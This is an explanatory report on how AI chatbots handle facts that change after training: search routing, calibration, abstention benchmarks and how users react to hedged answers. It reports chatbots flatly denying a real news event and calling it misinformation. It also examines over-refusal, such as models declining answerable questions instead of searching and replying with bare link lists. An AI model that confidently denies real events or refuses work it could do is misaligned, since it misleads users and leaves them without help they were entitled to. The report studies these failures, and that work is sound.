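On January 3, 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also rejected the premise, saying that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any reports to the contrary were probably misinformation. According to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

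Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. It also quoted Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, who argued similarly that a language model on its own is stuck at the time of its training and that the parts companies add to it are only more or less reliable.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. On January 5 it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. The center argued in CJR that it is "a product defect" when a company advertises live search but its product doesn't use it for a simple question about the news.

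The Tow Center has the better argument on this point. Old training data explains why the model couldn't answer from memory, but not why a product with a search tool failed to use it. Two competitors got the same event right that day.

Its retest is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's test, found the problem gone, and suspected that OpenAI had already patched it. If so, the correct answer on January 5 shows only that the patch worked. There were also far more news reports to find by then. Asking the same question many times on January 3 would have shown whether ChatGPT's routing was inconsistent or always failed on that question.

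Perplexity's spokesperson gave Wired a different explanation, saying the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. CJR objects to Wired's advice to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past, because it makes users responsible for routing decisions like this one, which they can't see or control.

Neither explanation accounts for the denial. Even without searching, ChatGPT should have said it couldn't tell, because the event happened after its cutoff. Perplexity's "as of late 2025" was accurate but helped the user little, because the same answer dismissed the news as misinformation. A simple routing rule would have caught both mistakes: if a user mentions a major event that the model doesn't remember and that could have happened after its cutoff, the model should search before replying.

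### Recognizing that an answer may have changed

That rule relies on the user mentioning the event. If a user just asks who the president of Venezuela is, the assistant has to judge for itself how soon the answer might change.

Piryani and colleagues tested this with RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions sorted into their twelve classes by how soon the answer changes. Six open models, given only the question, chose the right class 29% to 40% of the time. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the best of them, Google's Gemma 3, was right 52% of the time, and right or one class away 79% of the time.

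The answer key is uncertain. Another model, Llama 3.3, classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the answer. When graduate students classified 240 of the questions, their majority choice matched the key 76% of the time. So some of the models' judgments that were marked as errors were probably reasonable.

The assistant needs only a rough estimate of how often a fact changes to decide whether to use a tool or send the user to one. If its information is 11 months old, it should look up a share price whether the price is likely to change within an hour or within a few hours. The serious mistake is to treat a fact that changes every year as one that changes once in a generation.

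The pace of change can itself change, which is a harder problem. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change several times a day during the Games and then stay the same for years. Venezuela's presidency normally stays in the same hands for years, but it changed hands overnight in January 2026. RecencyQA has 1,121 questions whose answers change at different rates in different situations. Gemma 3 classified the same question under two descriptions of the situation, each calling for a different class. It was right 47% of the time on one and 45% on the other, but right on both only 15% of the time. Two unrelated guesses with those success rates would both be right 21% of the time, so the model seems to have often kept the same class when the situation changed.

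Commercial models can be good at deciding when to search, at least when the question contains a clue. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news published on November 17 and 18, 2025, and another 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others.

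But 58% of the news questions included a year or a word such as "recent" or "today", while only one of the 200 other questions did. The study scored models from −1 to 1, with credit for searching and then answering correctly. Both models scored about 0.84 on news questions with such a clue and less than 0.6 on those without one. Some of the gap may come from searches that were harder to get right. Still, "Who is the prime minister?" has no such clue except the present tense, and most people phrase questions about present facts that way.

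Mistral Small, another model in the study, often failed at a later step. It searched for only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. For 90 of the others, it chose "not enough information" instead of searching. Its prompt limited searches to current information or obscure facts, but Grok had the same instruction and searched far more. Anthropic's instruction to look for a suitable tool before claiming not to have one targets a similar failure.

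An assistant can also search for the wrong thing. *BlindToChange* examined cases in which AI agents missed that somebody had died or left a post. In 125 of the failures that one of the researchers checked by hand, the agent had run at least one search, but none relevant to the change. An assistant that drafts an invitation to the prime minister might similarly look up the postal address but take the name from memory.

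### When searching does harm

Searching for everything would avoid these misses, but it would take time and money. It can also make an assistant less likely to say that a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future or things nobody knows, some contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some left out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the American state).

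With search, the models' accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of replies that rightly held back, for instance by admitting doubt or asking what the user meant, fell from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for almost two-thirds of that fall. For the other eight, the share fell only slightly, from about 53% to 50%.

The models did worst on questions that left something out. They held back from answering only 28% of these questions without search and 22% with it. The pharmacy question has the same problem. A search for opening hours will nearly always find a pharmacy, but the assistant can't tell from the pharmacy's page whether it is the one the user meant. The assistant should find out which street the user means before it searches.

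Xie and colleagues offer the explanation that people mostly write about what they know, so a search seldom finds a page explaining that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. The models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more when all the results indicated this, but less than 20% of the time when all the results seemed to support an answer. A search for how many people are asleep right now is likely to have the same problem.

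In six of the models, adding a line to the prompt saying they may decline to answer raised the abstention rate from 50% to 60% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Adding examples of good refusals raised the abstention rate to 63% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Both changes seem worth the loss in accuracy.

These results don't justify searching less for live-state questions. When the researchers replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%. Very few of those questions can have depended on recent events, so the study provides little evidence about searches for facts that have changed since training.

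### Old pages and unreliable sources

How much a search helps depends partly on the age of the pages it finds. Suppose a model's memory of the British prime minister is 11 months old. At the recent rate of one change every 20 months, the remembered name has a 58% chance of still being right. A name from a six-month-old article has a 74% chance, and one from an article published last week has a 99% chance. A search that returns only old pages can leave the assistant almost as unsure as before, while making the answer look freshly checked.

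An article published this morning can repeat last year's aircraft count, so the assistant should look for the date of the figure itself. If the page doesn't give one, the assistant should say so. How recent the information must be depends on the question, so yesterday's page is fine for checking who is prime minister but not for finding the current price of a share.

Voting deadlines and polling places change from one election to the next, and pages about earlier elections stay online. The rules change too. ISD, a research group that collected 2,400 chatbot answers about elections, chose its ten states partly because of recent changes in voting procedures or eligibility.

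Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search products with questions people commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample stated a wrong or outdated fact. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. On voting questions, about a third of Claude's answers had such errors, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes another study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated, but that figure includes answers that only left something out.

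Failure to search probably doesn't explain most of these errors. The products gave about ten citations per answer across the whole project, so many of the wrong answers must have had sources. But Gardner doesn't separate outdated answers from other mistakes, and one product could have seldom searched despite that average.

One remedy is to connect the assistant to a source that somebody keeps up to date. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now gets registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials and monitors changes. ChatGPT also links to official sites in its answers and gets live vote counts from The Associated Press after the polls close.

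Access to a good source helps only if the assistant uses it. The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every American county. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements for trusted election data did not prevent significant errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't on the ballot. Many errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-written. Such a page can be new and still wrong, so the assistant has to judge the source separately from the date. For a voting deadline, the assistant should trust an election office's page over a newer page by an unknown author.

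### When a lookup fails

A tool can return an error, an empty list, or pages that don't answer the question. The assistant may then answer from memory and present the answer as something it looked up. One safeguard is to give the model a set phrase for reporting failure. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) describes a system in which a model is prompted to summarize the retrieved documents using only what they contain, and to write "No helpful information found" if none of them is relevant. The next step then receives that message instead of a guess.

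The user needs the same information. A good reply might be: "I searched for today's hours but found only a page from 2024, which gives a closing time of six." If the assistant answers from memory instead, it should say so.

The assistant also shouldn't treat an empty search as proof that nothing happened. Perplexity told Barrett that "credible reporting" did not support his question after major news organizations had already published the story. "I found no reports of this" would have been an honest description of a failed search. An empty search is decent evidence against an event that would have made headlines days ago, but weak evidence against something that happened within the past hour or that nobody would report, such as a pharmacist going home early.

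### What makes a referral useful

Sometimes the assistant has no tool to call. With search switched off, the five models Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested declined to answer 43% to 77% of the news questions, so they often recognized that they lacked the information. The test only let them decline by choosing "not enough information", but an assistant in a conversation can also tell the user where to look.

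A useful referral names a source the user can reach and explains what to look for there. It also gives the assistant's best estimate in the meantime, if that estimate is worth having. A brush-off leaves the user to work all this out:

| Question | Brush-off | Useful referral |
|---|---|---|
| What time is it? | "I don't have real-time information." | "I have no clock here, but your phone or computer will show the time." |
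| Who is the UK prime minister? | "Please consult a reliable source." | "Keir Starmer, as of April 2026, but that may have changed. The British government's website names the current one." |
| How many aircraft are in the air? | "That number is always changing." | "Usually 10,000 to 15,000. Flightradar24 has a live count. Look for aircraft in the air now, since flights per day is a much bigger number." |
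| Is the pharmacy on my street open? | "Opening hours vary." | "On a weekday afternoon, probably. A map app will list its hours, but phone first if it's a long trip." |

The warning about flights per day is the most valuable part of the reply about aircraft, because sending users to the tracker doesn't help them if they misread it.

A list of links can also be a brush-off. *AI and Elections*, a study by the American democracy group States United, found that around February 2, 2026, Google's AI began replacing its written summaries with links, more often for election questions than for others. The new replies had no explanation and didn't consistently recommend official state sites. This kept Google from stating an outdated deadline, but voters still had to guess which link to trust. States United also criticized chatbots for giving accurate answers without a referral, because the voter then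 has no official page to check.

The source must also be one the user can read, because an English page from the right office is of little use to a voter who reads only Spanish. In the test of voting questions, 32% of the Spanish questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Gardner reported that when Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

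An assistant with working tools should still refer the user elsewhere in some cases. If the user can check the answer better than any tool can, such as whether the pharmacy across the street is open, the assistant should suggest looking. If a mistake could have serious consequences and an official source is authoritative, as with a voting deadline, the assistant should give the answer it found and link to the election office. It should send the user away without an answer mainly when it has found nothing reliable and its own estimate would be little better than a guess.

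## Do models know when they do not know?

When a lookup has failed, an assistant should offer its own estimate only if that estimate is better than a guess, so it needs a sense of how likely it is to be right. Researchers measure this with calibration tests, which compare a model's confidence with how often its answers are correct, and abstention tests, which check whether it declines questions it can't answer. Most of these tests use facts that don't change, so a good result is weaker evidence that a model can judge its own answers to questions such as who the prime minister is today.

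### Getting a confidence from a model

When a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, therefore use the geometric mean:

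confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model writes a name in three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, their product is 0.68 and the confidence is 0.88.

This figure depends on the wording as well as the fact. A model that puts all its probability on one officeholder may still divide it between "Keir Starmer" and "Sir Keir Starmer". Companies also often hide the probabilities. Epstein and colleagues could use them for only one of the three commercial models they studied, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, because the other companies' interfaces didn't provide enough of them.

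A user can ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is only generated text and may not match how often the model is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities with the right prompt, but also several studies that found stated confidence to be an unreliable measure of uncertainty.

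The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten give the same name, the confidence in that name is 80%. This requires ten answers instead of one, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that such mistakes are common, at least in estimation.

All three methods can fail on a live-state question. Suppose that a user asks a model with an April 2026 cutoff and no tools who the British prime minister is, and that it is now the end of November. The model might write "Keir Starmer" with a token probability of 0.98 and repeat it in ten answers out of ten. It remembers April correctly, but the answer has been wrong since July. What the user needs is closer to this:

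chance of being right now ≈ chance the memory was right when it formed × chance of no change since

At Britain's recent rate of one change every 20 months, the chance of no change in seven months is about 0.70, so the model's confidence should be about 0.98 × 0.70, or 0.69. Token probabilities and repeated answers mostly measure the 0.98. A stated percentage could cover both factors, but only if the model has the current date and takes the elapsed time into account before it replies.

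### How to compute calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
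|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 points |

ECE = 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.10

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The example model is overconfident when it gives 90% and underconfident when it gives 50%, and both errors raise the total.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The example model got 72 of the 100 questions right, so it could have scored a perfect 0 by giving 72% confidence every time, but identical confidence levels wouldn't help in deciding which answers to look up.

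Averaging can also hide overconfidence about changing facts. Suppose that a model gives 80% confidence to 50 answers about settled facts and 50 about office-holders. If 98% of the first group and 62% of the second are right, then 80% of all the answers are right and the ECE is 0. Yet the model's confidence is 18 points too low for the settled facts and 18 points too high for the office-holders. A tester can find this only by scoring the two groups separately.

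### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model's stated confidence in an answer can depend on whose answer it is presented as. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate answers to multiple-choice questions, some presented as the model's own and some as the user's. The models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. The study generally found no clear difference between models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones.

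The study also used a check that needs no answer key. Only one of the four options is right, so the probabilities a model gives them should add up to 100%. A similar check would work for a live-state question. If a model gives an 80% chance that Starmer is still prime minister and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that somebody else has replaced him, at least one of those figures is wrong.

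These results matter when an assistant names the prime minister and the user asks "Are you sure?" The assistant is then rating its own answer, which is when its confidence is most likely to be too high. A developer could instead ask for the rating in a new conversation and present the answer as somebody else's. That would probably lower the rating, but the study doesn't show that it would make the rating accurate for facts that change.

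### How often ranges contain the truth

For quantities, the usual test is coverage, the share of a model's intervals that contain the true value. Coverage should be 90% for 90% intervals, but the best model in Qin and Andriushchenko's 2026 test reached 79.1%.

Epstein and colleagues found that asking a model for a higher level of confidence may not make its intervals more likely to contain the answer. They used 500 estimation questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59%, and its 99% intervals 64%.

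The proposed explanation is that a model considers only part of the range of possible answers each time someone asks. Suppose that part holds 65% of the probability and its position varies at random. A 99% interval within it then covers 0.99 × 65%, or about 64%, of the total probability, and a 90% interval covers about 59%. GPT-4o-mini's results roughly follow this pattern, although the observed coverage didn't rise steadily with the target.

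If this explanation is right, a developer can recover the full range by asking the model many times. For a 90% interval, the developer would take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. This works because the slices fall in different places, so the lowest and highest ends show how far the full range extends. It doesn't help if the full range is itself out of date.

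Intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were better than the ones it gave when asked for an interval. The questions asked only for the answer's power of ten, so the model could answer with a whole number, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each one. They added up these probabilities, starting with the most likely number, until the total reached the target confidence level. The interval ran from the lowest to the highest number included. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true answer, rose from 63% to 85% for 90% intervals and from 64% to 90% for 99% intervals.

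Another method, conformal prediction, corrected the ranges of all three commercial models almost completely. It uses questions with known answers to work out how much to widen the ranges. For each question, the developer measures the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the range, and counts it as negative if the value is inside the range. With 100 such questions and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the distances from smallest to largest and extends every new range by the 91st distance at each end. If that distance is £8 for taxi fares, a range of £35 to £70 becomes £27 to £78.

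The method guarantees the target coverage only if the new questions are like the old ones. Live-state questions break this condition because the model's information keeps getting older. For a quantity that drifts, such as a price, typical changes grow with the square root of time, so they are about 3.5 times as large after 12 months as after one. A correction based on questions from the first month would be too small by the end of the year. The developer would need to make a separate correction for each age of information or repeat the measurement regularly.

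Epstein and colleagues tested small commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on questions whose answers don't change, so their coverage figures are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026. Their finding about the 99% intervals is still a reason to check a model's ranges before trusting the percentage attached to them.

### Calibration on events after the cutoff

Forecasting tests come closer to live-state questions because the answers depend on events after a model's training cutoff. Many use prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%.

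*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. The study lists knowledge cutoffs from April 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 to October 2025 for GPT-5.2. Each model received the question, the rules for settling it, and an instruction to be calibrated, with the explanation that answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time.

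That instruction wasn't enough. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and that most did worse than a forecaster who gave every question the base rate, which is the share of questions that end in "yes".

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported a much better result. On 1,367 events that had ended by October 11, 2025, all the selected models were better calibrated than the market prices. The leading commercial models also matched the market on a score that combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasts near 0% or 100% were common and help explain the gap between the best and worst models.

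The two tests used different events and prompts, so the models' skill may not be the main reason for the difference. Access to current information probably matters a great deal. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of a small open model. Before extra training, the model's error was 0.170 when it had neither search nor market prices, and 0.099 when it could see the market price. Training it on about 2,100 forecasting questions reduced those figures to 0.103 and 0.065. Seeing one current number, the market price, therefore helped about as much as the training did, though comparing separate runs gives only a rough estimate.

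A market's final price also reflects news that a model without search can't have seen. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the market's last price before midnight on the day of the model's cutoff. If nobody had traded by then, it uses the market's opening probability, which is 50% unless the market's creator chose another. This is a fair test of how well a model reasons from old information. But someone asking an assistant a question today could look up today's price, so today's price is the better standard for judging whether the answer is useful.

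For a model without tools, predicting a future event is much the same task as working out what happened after its cutoff, because in both cases it has to infer the likely outcome from older information. The poor Kalshi results are therefore a warning about assistants that answer with search switched off.

But the prompts in the forecasting tests make it obvious that the outcome is uncertain, whereas a question like "Who is the prime minister?" doesn't, so models may be even more overconfident in ordinary use. On the other hand, people on Kalshi mostly trade on events whose outcome is in doubt, while most office-holders are still in office a few months later. A model that is very sure the last office-holder it knows of is still in office will therefore be right more often than it would be on Kalshi.

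### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench tests whether a model declines when it should. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, and the researchers ran 20 models on it. They sorted the questions into six scenarios:

| Scenario | What is wrong with the question |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer. |
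| False premise | It assumes something untrue. |
| Stale | It concerns events after the model's training. |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience. |
| Underspecified context | The background information lacks a key detail. |
| Underspecified intent | It isn't clear what the user wants to know. |

The pharmacy question fits the stale scenario if the opening hours have changed, and the underspecified intent scenario if the assistant doesn't know which street the user means.

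The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model held back. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions that lacked necessary details. Larger models did no better on average, though the Llama models compared ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at declining to answer. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and recall fell by 24% on average. Raising one reasoning model's limit for reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but left its recall unchanged or lower. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of open models, so it may not describe the reasoning models that companies sell now.

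The finding most relevant to live-state questions comes from AbstentionBench's use of FreshQA, a set of questions that Vu and colleagues wrote to test search. AbstentionBench counted a FreshQA question as unanswerable if the right answer had changed since the model's cutoff. Models that answered more of the other questions correctly tended to be worse at declining the unanswerable ones. Knowledge itself may be the cause, because a model that learned that Starmer leads Britain can give his name, while one that never learned who leads Britain has to say it doesn't know.

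AbstentionBench's scoring can also mark down a model for answers that follow Anthropic's cutoff rule exactly. A model can't tell from memory whether a fact has changed, so it can't abstain only on the questions whose answers did change. Suppose it follows the rule by naming the last office-holder it knows for each of 100 countries and adding "as of April 2026, though that may have changed" each time. AbstentionBench counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstentions. If 26 of the offices have changed hands, the model's recall is 100%, but its precision, the share of its abstentions that were called for, is only 26%.

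The broad definition also counts very different replies as abstaining, including both "I don't know" and a detailed answer to part of the question. Low recall is therefore a serious failure, because it means that a model often gave no sign of doubt, but high recall doesn't show that the replies were useful.

The researchers used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched those of human markers 88% of the time. If its errors were random and equally common in both directions, a model that actually abstained on 90% of the questions would score about 80%, and one that abstained on 10% would score about 20%. Random errors would therefore make models look more alike, so they couldn't explain why reasoning models did worse. But the researchers checked the classifier only on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it might have misclassified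 reasoning models' replies more often.

AbstentionBench also predates current models. The newest models it tested are from late 2024 and early 2025, and developers have released several generations since.

### Recognizing the problem and answering anyway

Some of these failures occur even though a model has detected the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite answer.

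In *Answering the Unanswerable*, Liu and colleagues looked more closely at this in five open reasoning models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems made unsolvable, for instance by removing a necessary fact, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In the main comparison, the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In the other cases, they invented the missing information or repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

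The researchers then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been repeating the same reasoning, it could correctly answer "I don't know". Many of the models could also explain what was wrong with the problem. These explanations are weaker evidence, because the researchers revealed that the problem was unanswerable when they asked for an explanation.

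Checking the models' internal activity avoids this weakness. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only the numbers inside the model as it worked. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most models, where guessing would score about 50%. So the models usually had the information they needed to decline, but it didn't influence the final answer enough.

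This may not apply to outdated facts. A careful reader can find the gap in the text of an unsolvable problem, but "Who is the prime minister?" is a complete question, and nothing in it conflicts with what the model learned in training. The same kind of classifier might show that a model distinguishes facts that change from facts that don't, which would help in deciding when to search. But it couldn't detect whether a particular fact had changed after training, because the model has no information about that.

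### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, provides results for the models of late 2026. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without tools, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

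Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that weren't fully correct. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, gets 200 wrong, partially answers 20 and declines 180. Its hallucination rate is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%, although only 20% of all its replies were wrong. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, so a model that declined every question would get 0%, the best possible score.

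Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model with a high rate can still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than every other model in the November comparison except Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so we can estimate how the October models' replies divide into right, wrong and declined. The last two columns of the table apply the scoring from decision theory, which deducts c points for a wrong answer. Partial answers count as declining.

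| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Share of attempts that were right | Points at c = 3 | Points at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 79% | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 92% | 43 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 96% | 42 | 30 |

Opus 5.5 scores best of the three if there is no penalty for wrong answers, because it gives the most right ones. It falls behind Carbon once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.6 points. Argon, which has the least knowledge or is the least likely to share it, scores best when the penalty is very large. Based on the same results, a company could therefore reasonably choose one model for a pub quiz and another for medical questions.

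Researchers call it knowledge-aware refusal when a model declines the questions it would get wrong and still answers those it would get right. OpenAI's models improved at this during 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an older version of the test, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. Artificial Analysis doesn't consider those scores directly comparable with scores on the new version. On the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) had by September measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Declining more questions at random would have lost Astra some right answers too, so it must have either declined mostly questions it would have got wrong or learned enough new facts to make up the loss.

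The improvement wasn't steady. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59%.

Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to measure knowledge, and a low rate doesn't show that a model will be careful with facts that change. Argon's 4% means that it seldom invents an answer when it can't recall one. But a model with an April 2026 cutoff can recall the British prime minister, so the habit of declining when memory fails may never apply. To avoid a stale answer, the model has to question whether what it clearly remembers is still true.

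Two studies described earlier, Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news test and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, are closer to the case of present facts a model cannot observe. Models in both often declined to answer when they lacked recent information, but the rate varied widely and the prompts were quite unlike an ordinary chat.

### Evidence on over-refusal

There is much less evidence about models that decline too often. Kirichenko and colleagues report that most of the models' abstentions were on questions where the model should have abstained, so they focused on recall, the share of such questions on which models did abstain.

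High precision is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a test has 900 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones, and a model declines half of each at random. Its precision is 90%, even though it declined half of the questions it could have answered. If ordinary users ask the same kinds of questions in the opposite proportions, its precision falls to 10%. The share of answerable questions that a model declines would be a better measure of over-refusal.

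Gemini 4 Argon may be an example of over-refusal. For every 100 questions, Carbon gave ten more right answers than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones. If Argon knew as much as Carbon and just declined more often, it had about an 80% chance of being right on the extra questions it declined. By Chow's rule, declining them makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. But Carbon may know more than Argon. Testing this would require making Argon answer the questions it declined and counting how many it got right.

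Models can abstain more often without losing many good answers. Liu and colleagues built a system that detects internal signs that a problem is unsolvable and prompts the model to stop. On one set of problems, the five models' abstention rates rose from 17–54% to 61–78%, while their accuracy on solvable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 percentage points. The line that Xie and colleagues added to their prompt, permitting models to decline, also reduced accuracy only slightly.

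Those two results concern questions with no good answer. Declining is more often a mistake when the assistant could find the answer. Mistral Small, for example, declined news questions instead of searching, though it could often have found the answers. Declining can also be a mistake when the assistant could give a useful estimate, but neither AbstentionBench nor AA-Omniscience scores an honest range separately. A model that declined to estimate the number of aircraft in the air, when it could have answered "usually 10,000 to 15,000", might do well on both.

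## How should an uncertain answer be worded?

Users see only the wording of a reply, so the wording has to show how much they should rely on the answer. Withholding every doubtful answer would avoid the problem, but it would also discard many correct ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% this way loses more than half of its correct answers.

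### How users react to hedges

People are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones by their wording alone. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 122 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. The participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence. When one right answer was compared with one wrong answer, the participants had given the right one the higher estimate about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, measured by token probabilities, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

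The researchers showed another 179 people model answers worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with explanations of different lengths. Participants were more confident in answers that sounded surer and in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them spot wrong answers. When the researchers counted only replies whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging whether the answers were right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

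A user who can look things up is in a better position. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which answered half of the questions correctly. For two groups of participants, half of the replies began with a hedge.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
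|---|---|---|
| No AI replies | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI replies without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The first-person hedge made people more accurate, but also less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, down from 3.25). The effects of the impersonal hedge were too small to rule out chance. Kim and colleagues chose at random which replies to hedge, so people couldn't use the hedges to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by making people more careful in general, which helps when the AI is wrong half the time.

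Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found much larger effects. They showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and chose to look the answer up after about 90% of the doubtful ones. Because they saw only the opening, these figures probably exaggerate the effect of a hedge in a full reply.

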